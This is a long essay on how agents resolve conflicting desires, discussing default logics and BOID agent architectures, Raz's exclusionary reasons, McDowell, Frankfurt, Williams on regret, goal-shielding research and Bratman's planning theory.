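Now suppose we guess that it will rain and she will stay dry. Rule 1 again gives us rain. Rule 2 contradicts the guess, so we can't use it to conclude that she gets wet. But its condition is met, and it still blocks rule 3, which it contradicts, because beliefs take priority over desires. We are left with rain alone, which is not what we guessed, so the guess is not an extension.

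If beliefs had no priority, rule 3 would have produced the missing conclusion, and the second guess would have been an extension too. The hiker could then have chosen to believe that she would walk through the rain and stay dry.

Giving beliefs priority doesn't prevent all wishful thinking, as Thomason shows with an example. Someone would like a decaf coffee and believes that she can have one only if decaf is available, but she has no idea whether it is. Her desire rule lets her conclude that she will have decaf, since she has no contrary belief to take priority. Her belief rule then lets her infer that decaf is available, so she ends up believing this because she wants some.

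Thomason doesn't think this makes the logic unsound. He suggests reading the extension as a description of the best outcome compatible with her beliefs. In that outcome she has her decaf, so decaf must be available. But the logic lacks any account of how she could bring the outcome about.

The problem with this reply is that Thomason introduced extensions as what an agent believes and wants, all things considered. If an extension only describes the best outcome, the customer can't use it to find out what is true.

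He therefore adds a second stage, in which the agent combines an extension with a list of actions to form a plan and checks whether it would work. The plan passes only if everything in the extension follows from her beliefs and the actions, without using her desire rules. If she believes that decaf is available, it follows that she will have some if she orders it, so the plan to order it passes. If she has no belief about whether decaf is available, this doesn't follow and the plan fails.

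The check can be too strict, because an agent that knows little may find that no plan passes even when trying something would be sensible. For example, the customer could ask whether there is any decaf. Thomason suggests extending the logic to cover actions that gather information, or adding probabilities.

The check can also be too lenient. Thomason shows this with a standard toy problem in AI, in which a robot moves blocks. The robot can't move a block that has another one on top of it, so if it moves block A, nothing was on top of A. Suppose the robot wants A to have nothing on it now, but doesn't know whether this is so. The plan "move A" passes the check because moving A implies that nothing was on it, even though moving A does nothing to clear it. Thomason thinks the solution is to represent causes explicitly, so that a plan has to bring about its goal and not merely be evidence for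 it, but he doesn't work this out.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, think instead that the mistake in the decaf example is to use the same kind of rule for desires as for beliefs. Belief rules run forward from what the agent has observed, but desire rules should run backward, from something the agent wants to what that would require. The customer's rule then becomes "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available". This gives her a condition to check, but she can't conclude from the rule that the condition holds. If she also believes that coffee is available, and that places with coffee have decaf, she can order.

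This seems closer to how people think. Someone who wants a decaf wonders whether there is any, rather than first concluding that there is some and then correcting herself.

An unmet condition can also produce a new desire. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, describe a traveller who unpacks in a hotel and finds that he has forgotten his toothpaste. He could buy some, but he doesn't know where to find a drugstore and has no time to look for one. He has no complete plan, but he now wants to know where a drugstore is. When he walks past one on the way to an appointment, he recognises the opportunity and goes in. So the list of desires may grow while the agent is still choosing which to pursue.

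Planning can reveal conflicts as well. Wassel and Thomason call two desires *practically incompatible* when no plan satisfies both. In their example, a computer scientist is invited to speak at a conference held at the same time as her family reunion. She finds the conflict only when she looks at the dates.

### Ranked fallbacks

So far, a desire that can't become a goal has simply dropped out. But people often have a second choice ready. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, build their logic around such rankings. Their example is Alice, who is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit her friend John. If she can't, she would like to visit her parents, who live near him, and if that is impossible too, she will watch a movie at home. They write this as a single rule:

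Saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a movie

The symbol ⊙ means roughly "or, failing that". Alice moves to the next option only when the previous one is unavailable.

Now suppose John is ill. Alice has another rule for this situation, which is not to visit him or, failing that, to keep the visit short. Her two rules conflict because her first choice under one is to visit John and under the other is not to. Alice hasn't seen John for a long time and has recently seen her parents, so she gives priority to the first rule. She will visit John but, following the second rule's fallback, keep the visit short.

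If Alice couldn't decide which rule mattered more, she would desire both to visit John and not to visit him, but neither rule would give her a goal. Governatori and colleagues let desires conflict, but they don't think an agent should adopt a goal while an equally strong desire opposes it. In Thomason's logic, Alice would have two extensions and would have to choose between them. Governatori and colleagues' more cautious approach avoids an arbitrary choice, but it could leave Alice with nothing to do on Saturday, even though she would be happy with any of her three options.

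The logic derives four kinds of attitude from the same rules:

- A *desire* is any option in a ranking that applies, unless a stronger rule favours its opposite.
- A *goal* is the best option in a ranking, after Alice has settled any clashes between rules.
- An *intention* is the best option that doesn't conflict with her beliefs.
- A *social intention* is the best option that conflicts with neither her beliefs nor any norm that applies to her.

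Here are the results for three different Saturdays:

| John's situation | Alice's main goal | Her intention | Her social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill at home | Visit John | Visit John | Visit John |
| Away at a rehabilitation hospital | Visit John | Visit parents | Visit parents |
| Confined to his home by a court, with visits banned | Visit John | Visit John | Visit parents |

When John is away, Alice still wants to visit him, but she believes she can't, so she intends to visit her parents. When he is confined to his home, she could visit him, but the law forbids it. The logic doesn't determine whether she obeys. She will visit her parents if she acts on her social intentions, or John if she acts on her intentions.

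Governatori and colleagues use "goal" in an unusual way, since visiting John remains Alice's goal even when she knows he is away. In the terms used so far, a goal of this kind is closer to a top-ranked desire. The effective preferences are what they call intentions and social intentions, because Alice might act on them.

If the facts and priorities are consistent, an agent provably never has both a goal and its opposite. The same is true of intentions and social intentions, but not of desires.

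The result covers only direct opposites, such as visiting John and not visiting him, so it doesn't guarantee that Alice can achieve all her goals together. If she also wants to go to the beach that afternoon, the logic detects a conflict only if she has a belief rule that visiting John means not going to the beach. The logic can then apply this rule to her goals, so if visiting John is a goal, not going to the beach becomes a candidate goal too.

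Applying belief rules to desires and goals in this way can have odd results. Alice usually takes John a box of chocolates when she visits, so the logic can derive a desire to take him chocolates from her desire to visit him. That seems reasonable, but a visit to the dentist usually hurts, and the same reasoning would derive a desire for pain from a desire to see the dentist, even though the patient doesn't want the pain. Governatori and colleagues say that priorities between rules can block such unwanted conclusions, but they accept that a person who goes to the dentist intends to suffer some pain. Many people would say instead that the patient expects the pain and puts up with it.

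The logic's main practical advantage is its speed. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all of an agent's attitudes grows in proportion to the size of the input, which they measure by counting the rules and the statements in them. They say that most comparable systems take exponential time, so each additional item can multiply the time required.

Thirty desires form more than a billion combinations, but the logic is fast because it compares only pairs of rules, using priorities that someone has already supplied. It therefore can't determine that saving and the course are together worth more than the holiday. A designer would have to work that out beforehand and build it into the priorities. Governatori and colleagues also admit that translating an ordinary description of a situation into rules like these is notoriously hard.

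### When several sets survive

Thomason's logic often leaves an agent with more than one extension. In Thomason's later version of the hiking example, the hiker has forgotten her rain gear. She thinks that it will rain, that she will get wet, and that she will stay wet unless she goes home. She doesn't want to stay wet, but she doesn't want to go home either. She can reason her way to either hiking on or going home, and the rules don't rank one above the other.

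Thomason says that the reasoning up to this point serves mainly to identify the conflict. To resolve it, the hiker has to compare the discomfort of wet clothes with the disappointment of a lost day. He doubts that the weighted sums described earlier would help her much. They work best when similar decisions recur, when there are suitable scales for measuring what matters, and when the trade-offs don't depend much on the circumstances. In 2016 he wrote that he was "not altogether happy" with his theory, though he still thought that logic could help explain how desires become practical.

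One way to reduce the number of extensions is to decide in advance which kinds of attitude take priority. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) applies this idea to software agents that have beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It lists fifteen types of conflict. Four are between attitudes of the same kind, such as a desire to smoke and a desire to be healthy. The other eleven involve two or more kinds.

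The agent starts with what it has observed and applies its belief rules until no more of them apply. It then applies one rule of the next kind in its order of priority and uses its belief rules again to work out the consequences. It repeats this until no rule applies. The order matters because an agent that applied its desires before its beliefs could conclude both that it will take a long vacation and that it can't get the time off.

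Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered by priority in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, which they call realistic. An agent is *social* if its obligations override its desires, *selfish* if its desires override its obligations, and *stable* if its existing intentions override both.

For example, an agent intends to go to a conference and has an obligation not to spend too much on it. It would like to stay in a good hotel, but it knows that a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A stable, social agent stays in a cheap hotel, and a stable, selfish one stays in the good hotel.

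These types are useful for designing software, but they describe people badly. Hardly anyone puts every obligation, however trivial, ahead of every desire. The order of the four kinds also can't settle conflicts within one kind, such as the one between smoking and health or those among our four desires. To handle those, a designer has to rank the individual rules or let the agent produce several extensions.

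Broersen and colleagues argue that an agent should work out whole extensions before resolving conflicts, even though it might seem more efficient to settle each conflict as soon as it comes up. They use an example from Frank Dignum and others. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and he can't do both. He also has a duty to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. Suppose the task itself is trivial, but Al would seem very unreliable if he let Bob down without telling him. If Al considers only the two promises, he will miss this, because the duty to tell Bob arises only once he has decided against Bob's task. He needs to work out everything that would follow from each choice before he makes it.

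After working out several complete extensions, the agent still has to pick one. Broersen and colleagues list six ways to do this and say that all have drawbacks. For example, the agent could pick at random or pick the extension that has the most in common with the others.

It could also choose the extension that satisfies the most desires. With our four desires, this correctly picks saving, the parents and the course, but only by luck, because the rule ignores how much each desire is worth. If the holiday were worth 10 instead of 6, the holiday and the parents would be worth 14 and the other set still 12, yet the rule would pick the same three desires. The count also depends on how we describe the desires. If we replaced the holiday with separate desires for sun, rest and good food, the holiday set would satisfy four desires, and the rule would choose it.

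Another of the six ways is to choose among beliefs first and then among desires, and Thomason gives a good reason for this order. Suppose the robot wants to clear block C. It has some reason to think that block A is on C and some reason to think that block B is, but it believes that only one of them can be. In one extension it moves A, and in the other it moves B. If it chose whichever plan had the better outcome, it might choose the one based on a false belief, which would be wishful thinking again. Thomason recommends that it first decide which belief is more likely to be true and then choose the best plan given that belief. If a failed attempt would do no harm, it could instead try one plan and then the other.

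This advice works less well when a mistake would be serious. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake will probably hold shouldn't treat this as settled and walk across it because that is the shortest way home. Thomason agrees that an agent shouldn't act on such a belief if being wrong would be disastrous. He leaves risk out of his logic, and says that adding it would require major changes to how the logic treats belief.

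All these methods assume that we know the agent's priorities. Wassel and Thomason think priorities depend on factors such as how strong an emotion is, how much the person values the outcome and how risky it is. They doubt that these factors always combine into a single ranking. Harsanyi's smoker, for example, feels the desire to smoke more strongly but values quitting more.

Priorities also change with circumstances. Wassel and Thomason consider a robot programmed to recharge when its battery falls below 50 percent. At 90 percent, it won't recharge even when it is idle next to a charging station. They suggest giving it a standing desire for more charge whenever the battery isn't full, with a priority that rises as the battery runs down. At 90 percent, almost anything else would take priority over recharging, but the robot would recharge if it had nothing else to do.

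### Compromises

Sometimes the best choice isn't in any of the extensions. Wassel and Thomason imagine a dieter tempted by a slice of cheesecake. His desire to eat it is exactly as strong as his desire to keep to the diet, and he can't do both. There are two extensions, one in which he eats the cheesecake and one in which he keeps to the diet.

A sensible diner might order a low-calorie dessert, which would partly satisfy his craving without ruining his diet. But this choice appears in neither extension, because he has no desire for a low-calorie dessert, and an extension can only contain what follows from his rules. Wassel and Thomason describe the competition between default rules as winner-take-all. They think allowing for compromise may require fundamental changes to the logic, and they leave the problem open.

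Redescribing the diner's desire as a desire for something sweet doesn't resolve the conflict, because he wants cheesecake, and a low-calorie dessert gives him only part of what he wants from it. Some other diners may really want just something sweet. A low-calorie dessert would satisfy both of their desires, so they never had a conflict.

A weighted sum can represent this, because it scores how well each option does on each desire. Suppose the diner gives the craving and the diet equal weight and scores his options out of ten:

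| | Craving | Diet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheesecake | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No dessert | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Low-calorie dessert | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The low-calorie dessert has the highest total. If it were so unpleasant that it scored only 2 for the craving, its total would be 9, and either of the other options would be better. So the method can distinguish good compromises from bad ones, provided the diner can supply the scores.

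Our first example has the same limitation as the default rules. We assumed that the woman either takes a long holiday or doesn't, and found the best set was worth 12. Suppose a weekend away would be worth 3 to her and would cost so little that she could still save, visit her parents and take the course. She could then have all four, worth 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 15. Checking all sixteen combinations of her original desires would not have revealed this, because the weekend away wasn't among those desires.

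## When a desire is set aside instead of outweighed

A weighted sum counts every desire, including the ones that lose. The diner who orders the low-calorie dessert has still given his craving for cheesecake some weight. But people sometimes leave a desire out of a decision altogether. A judge who dislikes a defendant, for example, should give that dislike no weight at all when she passes sentence.

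### The strengthening test

Suppose a manager is choosing between two job applicants, a stranger who scores 8 out of 10 on merit and a friend who scores 6. She would like her friend to get the job. If she counts this desire as worth 1 point, her friend's total is 7, so she hires the stranger. If she instead keeps a promise to her colleagues to judge on merit alone, her friend's total stays at 6, and she still hires the stranger.

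Her decision is the same either way, so we can't tell from it whether she counted the desire. To find out, we can ask whether her decision would change if the desire were stronger. Suppose she and her friend had grown much closer, and the desire was worth 3 points. If she counts it, her friend's total is 9 and her friend gets the job. If she excludes it, the total stays at 6 however strong the desire is.

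The manager has excluded a desire from her decision, but her friend is still a candidate. If the friend's merit score rose to 9, the manager could hire her without breaking the promise. In Dietrich and List's theory, the friendship is not among the properties that motivate the manager.

The test cannot distinguish a desire that is excluded from one that has low priority. The manager might put merit first and let friendship decide only between equally good applicants. Strengthening the desire would then never reverse her choice, even though she does count it. To tell the two cases apart, we also have to ask what she would do if both applicants scored 8.

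| How she treats her desire to help her friend | If the desire became much stronger | If the applicants tied on merit |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs it against merit | She hires her friend | She hires her friend |
| She uses it only to break ties | She hires the stranger | She hires her friend |
| She excludes it | She hires the stranger | She tosses a coin |

Both tests concern what the manager decides, which may differ from what she does. Someone who has resolved to ignore a craving may give in when it gets strong enough, but that wouldn't show he had been weighing it all along.

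### Reasons not to act on other reasons

The manager's promise gives her a reason to hire the better applicant and a reason not to act on her friendship. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, called the second type an *exclusionary reason*. It is a second-order reason, meaning a reason about other reasons, while a first-order reason is a reason for or against doing something. According to Raz (1999), in *Practical Reason and Norms*, first published in 1975, every rule combines a reason to do what the rule requires with an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against it. He explains orders, promises and decisions in the same way. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, records that Raz called exclusion the book's "central new idea concerning practical reason".

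In one of Raz's examples, a woman called Ann has to accept or refuse a complicated investment by midnight. She has had a long day and is too tired to trust her judgement, so she refuses without working out whether the offer is good, though she may suspect that it is. A better offer wouldn't change her mind, because she doubts her ability to tell how good an offer is.

When an exclusionary reason conflicts with a reason that it covers, the exclusionary reason always wins, however weighty the other is. But it covers only some reasons. The manager's promise excludes her friendship and perhaps her liking for people who went to her old school, but not the discovery that the stranger has forged his references. Raz also allows people to keep thinking about the reasons they exclude. The manager can wish that her friend had interviewed better, as long as she doesn't act on the wish.

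Some critics suggest that exclusion is only very heavy weighting. On this view, the promise is an ordinary first-order reason that far outweighs friendship. The strengthening test seems to count against this view, but a critic can reply that we haven't imagined a strong enough friendship.

Trivial promises are a better test of whether a desire is set aside or outweighed. Suppose a man has promised to return his neighbour's ladder on Saturday, but then doesn't want to get up from the sofa. The promise excludes that reason for staying home, but if he has sprained his ankle, he can fairly put off the errand. His wish to stay on the sofa may sometimes be stronger than his wish to spare the ankle would be. If only weight mattered, a promise heavy enough to beat the stronger wish would beat the weaker one too. So whether the promise prevails must depend on the kind of reason against it as well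 as on that reason's strength.

Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, describes obligations as reasons that we shouldn't fail to satisfy for certain kinds of reasons, which explains why an obligation feels like a restriction on our freedom. She quotes Ezequiel Monti, who says Raz can explain the strictness of obligations without appealing to their weight. An obligation can therefore be strict but quite unimportant, like the one about the ladder.

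A critic could still let the weights depend on the circumstances, so that laziness weighs nothing against a promise while a sprained ankle has its usual weight. This reproduces all of the man's decisions. But a rule that gives a desire zero weight, whatever its strength, excludes that desire, and the critic would still need to explain what sets the weight to zero, which Raz says is the promise.

Critics also object that people can't choose which reasons they act for. The manager can choose whom to hire, but perhaps she can't choose to hire the stranger *because of* his merit. Areias (2022), in *Getting Exclusionary Reasons Right*, replies that exclusionary reasons determine which reasons a person ought to act for, which usually isn't up to her. They aren't reasons to choose a motive. This reply helps with the theory of what people ought to do, but psychologists would have to find out how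 far a person who accepts an exclusionary reason can keep the excluded desire from influencing her.

Other critics think it unreasonable to ignore a valid reason completely. If the manager's friend would lose her home without the job, many people would want the manager to reconsider. Raz can reply that the promise never covered emergencies. That is plausible, but the limits of the promise have to depend on the kind of reason, as they do with the ladder. If he could redraw them whenever an excluded desire became strong enough, his view would make the same predictions as heavy weighting.

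### What a virtuous person doesn't weigh

The manager has to stop herself from acting on a reason that she still recognises. John McDowell thinks that a virtuous person often doesn't have to do this. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require, "a sort of perceptual capacity". A kind person can see that someone needs comforting without thinking of comforting them as kind, or even having the concept of kindness.

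McDowell says that when a brave person sees that she must help someone, she sees her reason to help as *silencing* the danger rather than outweighing it. In other circumstances the danger would give her a reason to stay away, but here it doesn't.

McDowell uses this idea to distinguish virtue from self-control. Two people might each find a wallet and return it. One has to overcome the temptation to keep the money, while the other just looks for the owner's address. Both do the right thing, but only the second is fully honest in McDowell's sense.

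We can apply the strengthening test by putting more money in the wallet. If the second person gave honesty a very large weight, the money would still count for something, and she should be a little more reluctant to return £2,000 than £20. If she isn't, heavy weighting doesn't describe her well. The test is harder to apply to courage because raising the danger may change what courage requires. For example, courage doesn't require anyone to enter a collapsing house to save a hat. So we would have to make the brave person more afraid while keeping the danger the same.

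McDowell's claim is partly about where moral reasons come from. David Bakhurst's *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends him against Philippa Foot, who argued that moral reasons depend on what a person desires. If the reason to return the wallet depended on a desire, we would expect a strong enough desire for money to outweigh it. McDowell thinks moral reasons don't depend on desires in this way and that, in a sense, people can't escape them.

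The main objection is that acting virtuously can mean losing something of value, and that a wise person knows this. Suppose a woman turns down a job she has wanted for years to look after her dying father. The job was worth having, so it would be odd to say that she had no reason to take it, and odder to think less of her for feeling the loss.

Some critics who accept this objection think they can still separate virtue from self-control, because a virtuous person may recognise a cost without being torn. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that these critics are at most half right. If the daughter is right to feel bad about losing the job, it is hard to explain why she should feel no pull towards taking it.

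McDowell's defenders can make the weaker claim that "silenced" means only that the daughter isn't tempted to take the job, not that she has no reason to take it. This claim is easier to defend against the objection, because people sometimes know exactly what they are giving up and feel no temptation to keep it. But it makes silencing a fact about her motivation. She still has a reason to take the job and sets it aside, as she would on Raz's account.

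### Ranking a desire or rejecting it

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt distinguishes conflicts that a person can settle by ranking their desires from conflicts in which the person rejects one of the desires, making it an "outlaw".

An earlier essay of his, *Identification and Externality*, has examples of a desire being outweighed and a desire being set aside. In the first, a man wants to go to a concert and also wants to see a film on the same evening. He decides on the concert, but if it has sold out, he will naturally go to the film. In the second, a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success and notices that he also has a jealous desire to hurt him. He decides to congratulate him, and if he misses his chance, he won't settle for hurting him as the next best thing.

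We can also ask what someone would do if their first choice became impossible. The film is a fallback, like Alice's plan to visit her parents if she can't visit John, but the jealous man wouldn't fall back on hurting his acquaintance. A defender of weights could answer that he also wants *not* to hurt the man, and that this desire still outweighs the jealousy after he has missed his chance. To rule this out, we have to return to the strengthening test and ask whether enough jealousy would make him decide that hurting the man was worth it.

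In this essay, Frankfurt says that a person rejects a desire by deciding to. Holton (2009), in his lecture notes *Identification*, explains that Frankfurt compares this with checking a sum, where at some point a person accepts an answer and decides it doesn't need checking again. A person can accept a desire as their own in this way without approving of it, and can accept one they consider trivial.

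Holton doubts that such decisions can do everything Frankfurt wants from them. Frankfurt seems to think that they remove inconsistency and make a person *wholehearted*, or undivided. But suppose someone decides in favour of desire A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each loser is out for good, the result depends on which pair comes first:

- If A meets B first, B is out, and C then beats A.
- If B meets C first, C is out, and A then beats B.
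- If C meets A first, A is out, and B then beats C.

Any of the three desires can win, and nothing about the desires themselves explains which one does. Holton adds that deciding separately whether to outlaw each desire wouldn't help, because the remaining desires might still conflict.

Frankfurt could reply that rejecting desires is only one part of resolving conflicts between them. Once the jealous man has rejected his wish to hurt his acquaintance, he may still have to choose between a concert and a film, which he can do by ranking them. This answers the objection about leftover conflicts but not the one about the cycle, since someone who rejects desires by comparing them in pairs still needs a reason to start with one pair rather than another.

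Frankfurt later assigned less power to decisions. In *The Faintest Passion*, as Holton reports, he holds that nobody can escape ambivalence by an act of will. The jealous man can decide to reject his jealousy and then discover that he is still of two minds. In lectures he gave in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) adds that people can approve of their desires, disapprove of them and try to change them because they can step back from them. But stepping back also makes people less spontaneous, and what they find often distresses them.

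Scanlon raises a different worry, that a rejected desire is still the person's own. He imagines a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter but doesn't think of them spontaneously when he makes plans. Knowing this, he always asks himself how she would feel before he commits to anything. His wife might appreciate the effort and still regret that he needs to make it. Scanlon thinks the same about someone who regularly feels greed or envy but never acts on it. Rejecting these feelings improves our assessment of the person, but the feelings still count in that assessment.

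This is a good objection to the view that people aren't answerable for desires they reject, but a weaker one to the distinction between ranking and rejecting. Scanlon himself separates what we can fairly judge a person for from what makes a desire fully theirs. The jealous man can be answerable for his jealousy even if he gives it no weight in deciding what to do.

### Regret for what was not done

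The losing desire may remain after the decision, and Bernard Williams thinks this is an important difference between desires and beliefs. His 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, begins with conflicts between beliefs. A man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964, and that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister who took office that month is a Conservative. The discovery itself tends to weaken at least one of his beliefs, because to believe something is to believe that it is true, and he now knows that they can't both be true.

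Discovering that two desires conflict doesn't weaken either of them. Williams's example is a thirsty, lazy man who is sitting comfortably a long way from the drinks. When he sees that he has to get up to have a drink, he is no less thirsty or comfortable.

Beliefs and desires also differ after a conflict ends. If the man in the first example decides that the person isn't a Conservative, he stops believing that the person is one. Williams admits that people sometimes say they can't help believing something they know is false, but he considers such cases secondary and even peculiar. A rejected desire, by contrast, can come back in several forms. Someone who turned down one house by the sea may want another, or may find that they want to live near water more generally. If no substitute exists and the opportunity has gone for good, the desire can return as regret.

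People also regret losing beliefs. A scientist may be sorry to give up a favourite theory, and a father may have to stop believing that his son survived a shipwreck. But Williams argues that the belief alone never explains the regret. The father grieves because he wanted his son to be alive. If he had mistakenly believed that a stranger survived, and had no wish either way, he could have corrected the mistake without regret. Wanting something, however, is enough to explain why someone is sorry to have missed it.

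People also drop desires without regret. A child who wants to be an astronaut may lose interest by age twelve and never miss it. This is consistent with Williams, who says only that a defeated desire *can* reappear. But it shows that a desire can disappear without being defeated by anything. A defeated desire can also persist, as the lazy man's thirst does if he stays in his chair. By contrast, deciding that a belief is false is normally the same event as ceasing to hold it.

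Williams thinks people may also drop desires deliberately. If two desires keep frustrating each other, it can be sensible to discourage one of them. But he warns against going as far as some ancient moralists, who recommended having as few desires as possible. A person who follows this advice in order to have a coherent life, he says, may miss out on having a life at all.

Postponed desires fit his account less neatly. If the concertgoer sees the film on Sunday instead, his desire to see it loses on Saturday, but he has nothing to regret. He doesn't need a substitute either, because he still has the original desire and only has to wait. An unfinished goal can be distracting in the meantime, but *Consider it done!* (2011) reports experiments in which making a specific plan reduced the intrusive thoughts that unfulfilled goals produced. The people who later carried out their plans were also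 the ones who had stopped having such thoughts. The article concludes that a plan suspends the drive towards a goal until the time set for it. Postponement therefore seems to be a third possible outcome for a losing desire, besides regret and disappearance.

We can't tell from a person's regret whether she counted the desire. The manager may be sorry that her friend didn't get the job, and may help the friend look for another, whether she weighed the friendship or excluded it, because her promise covered only the hiring decision. McDowell's virtuous person is a harder case. If the daughter regrets the job she gave up, she presumably still sees something good in it. That fits more easily with the weaker claim that she wasn't tempted.

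Williams is mainly challenging theories of moral conflict. Someone who breaks a promise for something more important may still feel that they owe the other person something, and may try to make it up to them, without doubting that they chose correctly. Williams objects to theories on which only one of the two obligations was ever genuine, because they imply that the person should be relieved to be rid of a mistake. In the Greek myth, Agamemnon kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Williams thinks it would be glib to call him irrational for lying awake afterwards, even if he had good reasons for killing her.

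To accept that both obligations are genuine, Williams has to block an argument that they lead to a contradiction. If I ought to do *a* and I ought to do *b*, it seems to follow that I ought to do both. But if I can't do both, then it isn't true that I ought to. Williams rejects the first step, which he calls the *agglomeration principle*. He points out that the matching principle fails for wants, since Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts this picture of moral conflict but considers the solution too crude. He would keep the principle when the person can do both things, so that someone who ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door still ought to do both.

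### Does commitment to one goal suppress others?

Psychologists have looked for something like exclusion in memory. In six studies of what they called *goal shielding*, reported in *Forgetting all else* (2002), James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski activated one of a person's goals and measured how readily the person's other goals came to mind. Such experiments usually measure reaction time. A participant sees a word connected with one goal and then responds to a word connected with another, and a slower response suggests that the second goal now comes to mind less readily.

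Shah and colleagues consistently found that activating a goal to which people were committed made their alternative goals less accessible. The effect varied with people's commitment, anxiety, depression and need for a definite answer. It was larger when the alternative served the same broader purpose as the active goal, and smaller when the alternative would help achieve the active goal. So when a woman runs to keep fit, the goal of running should suppress thoughts of swimming more than thoughts of getting a good night's sleep. This makes sense if shielding protects a goal from its substitutes.

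A goal that doesn't come to mind won't be weighed, but this differs somewhat from what the philosophers describe. Raz's manager can think about her friend as much as she likes, and the jealous man notices his jealousy and rejects it, whereas the runner has just stopped thinking about the pool. Shielding also comes in degrees, so a less accessible goal may still come to mind if the person wants it enough, and it would then fail the strengthening test.

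A later experiment comes closer to measuring which goals people take into account. In *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, Köpetz (2007) studied people who had two goals. Such people tend to limit themselves to means that serve both. For example, someone who wants a tasty, healthy lunch will consider fewer restaurants than someone who cares only about taste. In Köpetz's third study, high commitment to the main goal inhibited the second, and people then accepted as wide a range of means as they would have without the second goal.

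There seems to be no published direct replication of the 2002 studies, successful or not, and the evidence from related research is mixed. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) proposed that goal inhibition is a form of retrieval-induced forgetting. In the standard demonstration of that effect, people who practise recalling some items on a list later find it harder to recall related items they didn't practise. But Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018), in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, reanalysed earlier evidence that inhibition causes this forgetting and failed to replicate it. If they are right, the 2008 explanation is doubtful, though rival goals might still come to mind less readily for some other reason.

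The method of activating goals with words has also had problems. Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that people did better on a demanding mental task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain". When Harris, Coburn and colleagues tried to replicate this, their first experiment, with 98 participants, found no effect, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction. The claim that words can improve performance on a later task is more ambitious than the claim that one goal makes another slower to come to mind. The failed replication is still a reason for caution about goal shielding, and the six studies still need to be independently replicated.

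*Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) reports evidence from two field experiments that people can shield a goal on purpose. One experiment involved dieters, and the other involved people pursuing athletic goals. The researchers asked participants to make if-then plans for dealing with whatever might interfere, such as a craving for junk food or a disruptive thought during a competition. These plans helped people protect their goals. A dieter with such a plan can still like crisps, because she has decided in advance what to do when she wants some.

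## How intentions hold a choice in place

A dieter who has decided in advance what to do about a craving doesn't have to work it out with the crisps in front of her. According to Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), people constantly rely on such early decisions because they have limited time and limited powers of reasoning.

Decision theory usually describes an agent who compares all her options and picks the best. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that the longer this comparison takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that invalidate it. Someone who spends half an hour working out which train is best may find that it has left. If she started again after every change, she might never set off. People avoid this by deciding some things once and building their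 later decisions on them.

### What an intention adds to a desire

Thomason's traveller would like a nap but intends to catch a plane. Presumably she also wants to catch the plane. If she had only these two desires, with the one for the plane stronger at first, she would have to compare them again each time she felt more tired, and at some point the desire for a nap might be stronger. Bratman thinks her intention does three things that a desire doesn't.

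An intention controls what a person does, whereas a desire only has the potential to influence it. If a traveler wants a nap, whether she acts on that desire depends on what else she wants. But if she intends to catch a plane, and still intends to when it is time to go, she will normally go without making another decision.

An intention also resists reconsideration. She can change her mind, but something has to prompt it, such as news of a storm, and feeling sleepy again is not usually enough.

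Finally, an intention prompts reasoning about means. Once she has decided to catch the plane, she has to work out how to get to the airport. Someone who would merely like to see Lisbon one day has no such problem. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a woman who decides to read a certain book today. She now has to choose between borrowing it from the library and buying it, and she can concentrate on that choice instead of everything else she could do with her day.

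Intentions also affect what people take for granted. The traveller can book a taxi at her destination because she assumes she will land there. Thomason notes that settled beliefs limit later planning in much the same way. The man who has concluded that his porch light is off won't plan to turn it off.

The intention rules out an option, though the desire behind that option can still count in other choices. The traveller can't take a nap at home, but her tiredness is a good reason to sleep on the plane instead of reading. Intentions differ in this way from Raz's exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons at all.

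Some philosophers doubt that intentions are a separate kind of attitude. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* cites Velleman and Ridge, who think intentions consist of beliefs and desires. On such a view, the traveller's intention might be a strong desire to catch the plane together with a desire not to think about it any more. Cariani argues that this makes little difference to someone designing a software agent, because intentions would still function differently from other desires.

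### Plans with gaps in them

Plans would be much less useful if people had to settle every detail before starting. Bratman and colleagues describe a woman who has planned a lecture, a stop at a bookstore, a meeting and a trip to collect her child from school. She hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run, or how to pay for the book. Since she can't foresee much of what will happen, many details aren't worth settling yet.

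The gaps also affect which plans conflict. Suppose she plans to spend all her cash at lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, because she could use a credit card. By leaving the means open, she avoids having to choose between the two goals.

An agent can leave gaps in her plan, but she has to fill them in time. Bratman and colleagues call a plan *means-end coherent* if it contains as much detail about means as the agent believes she needs at that point. If she plans to collect a child from school at the end of the afternoon, she doesn't need to have chosen a route by lunchtime, but she does need one by the time school is about to finish.

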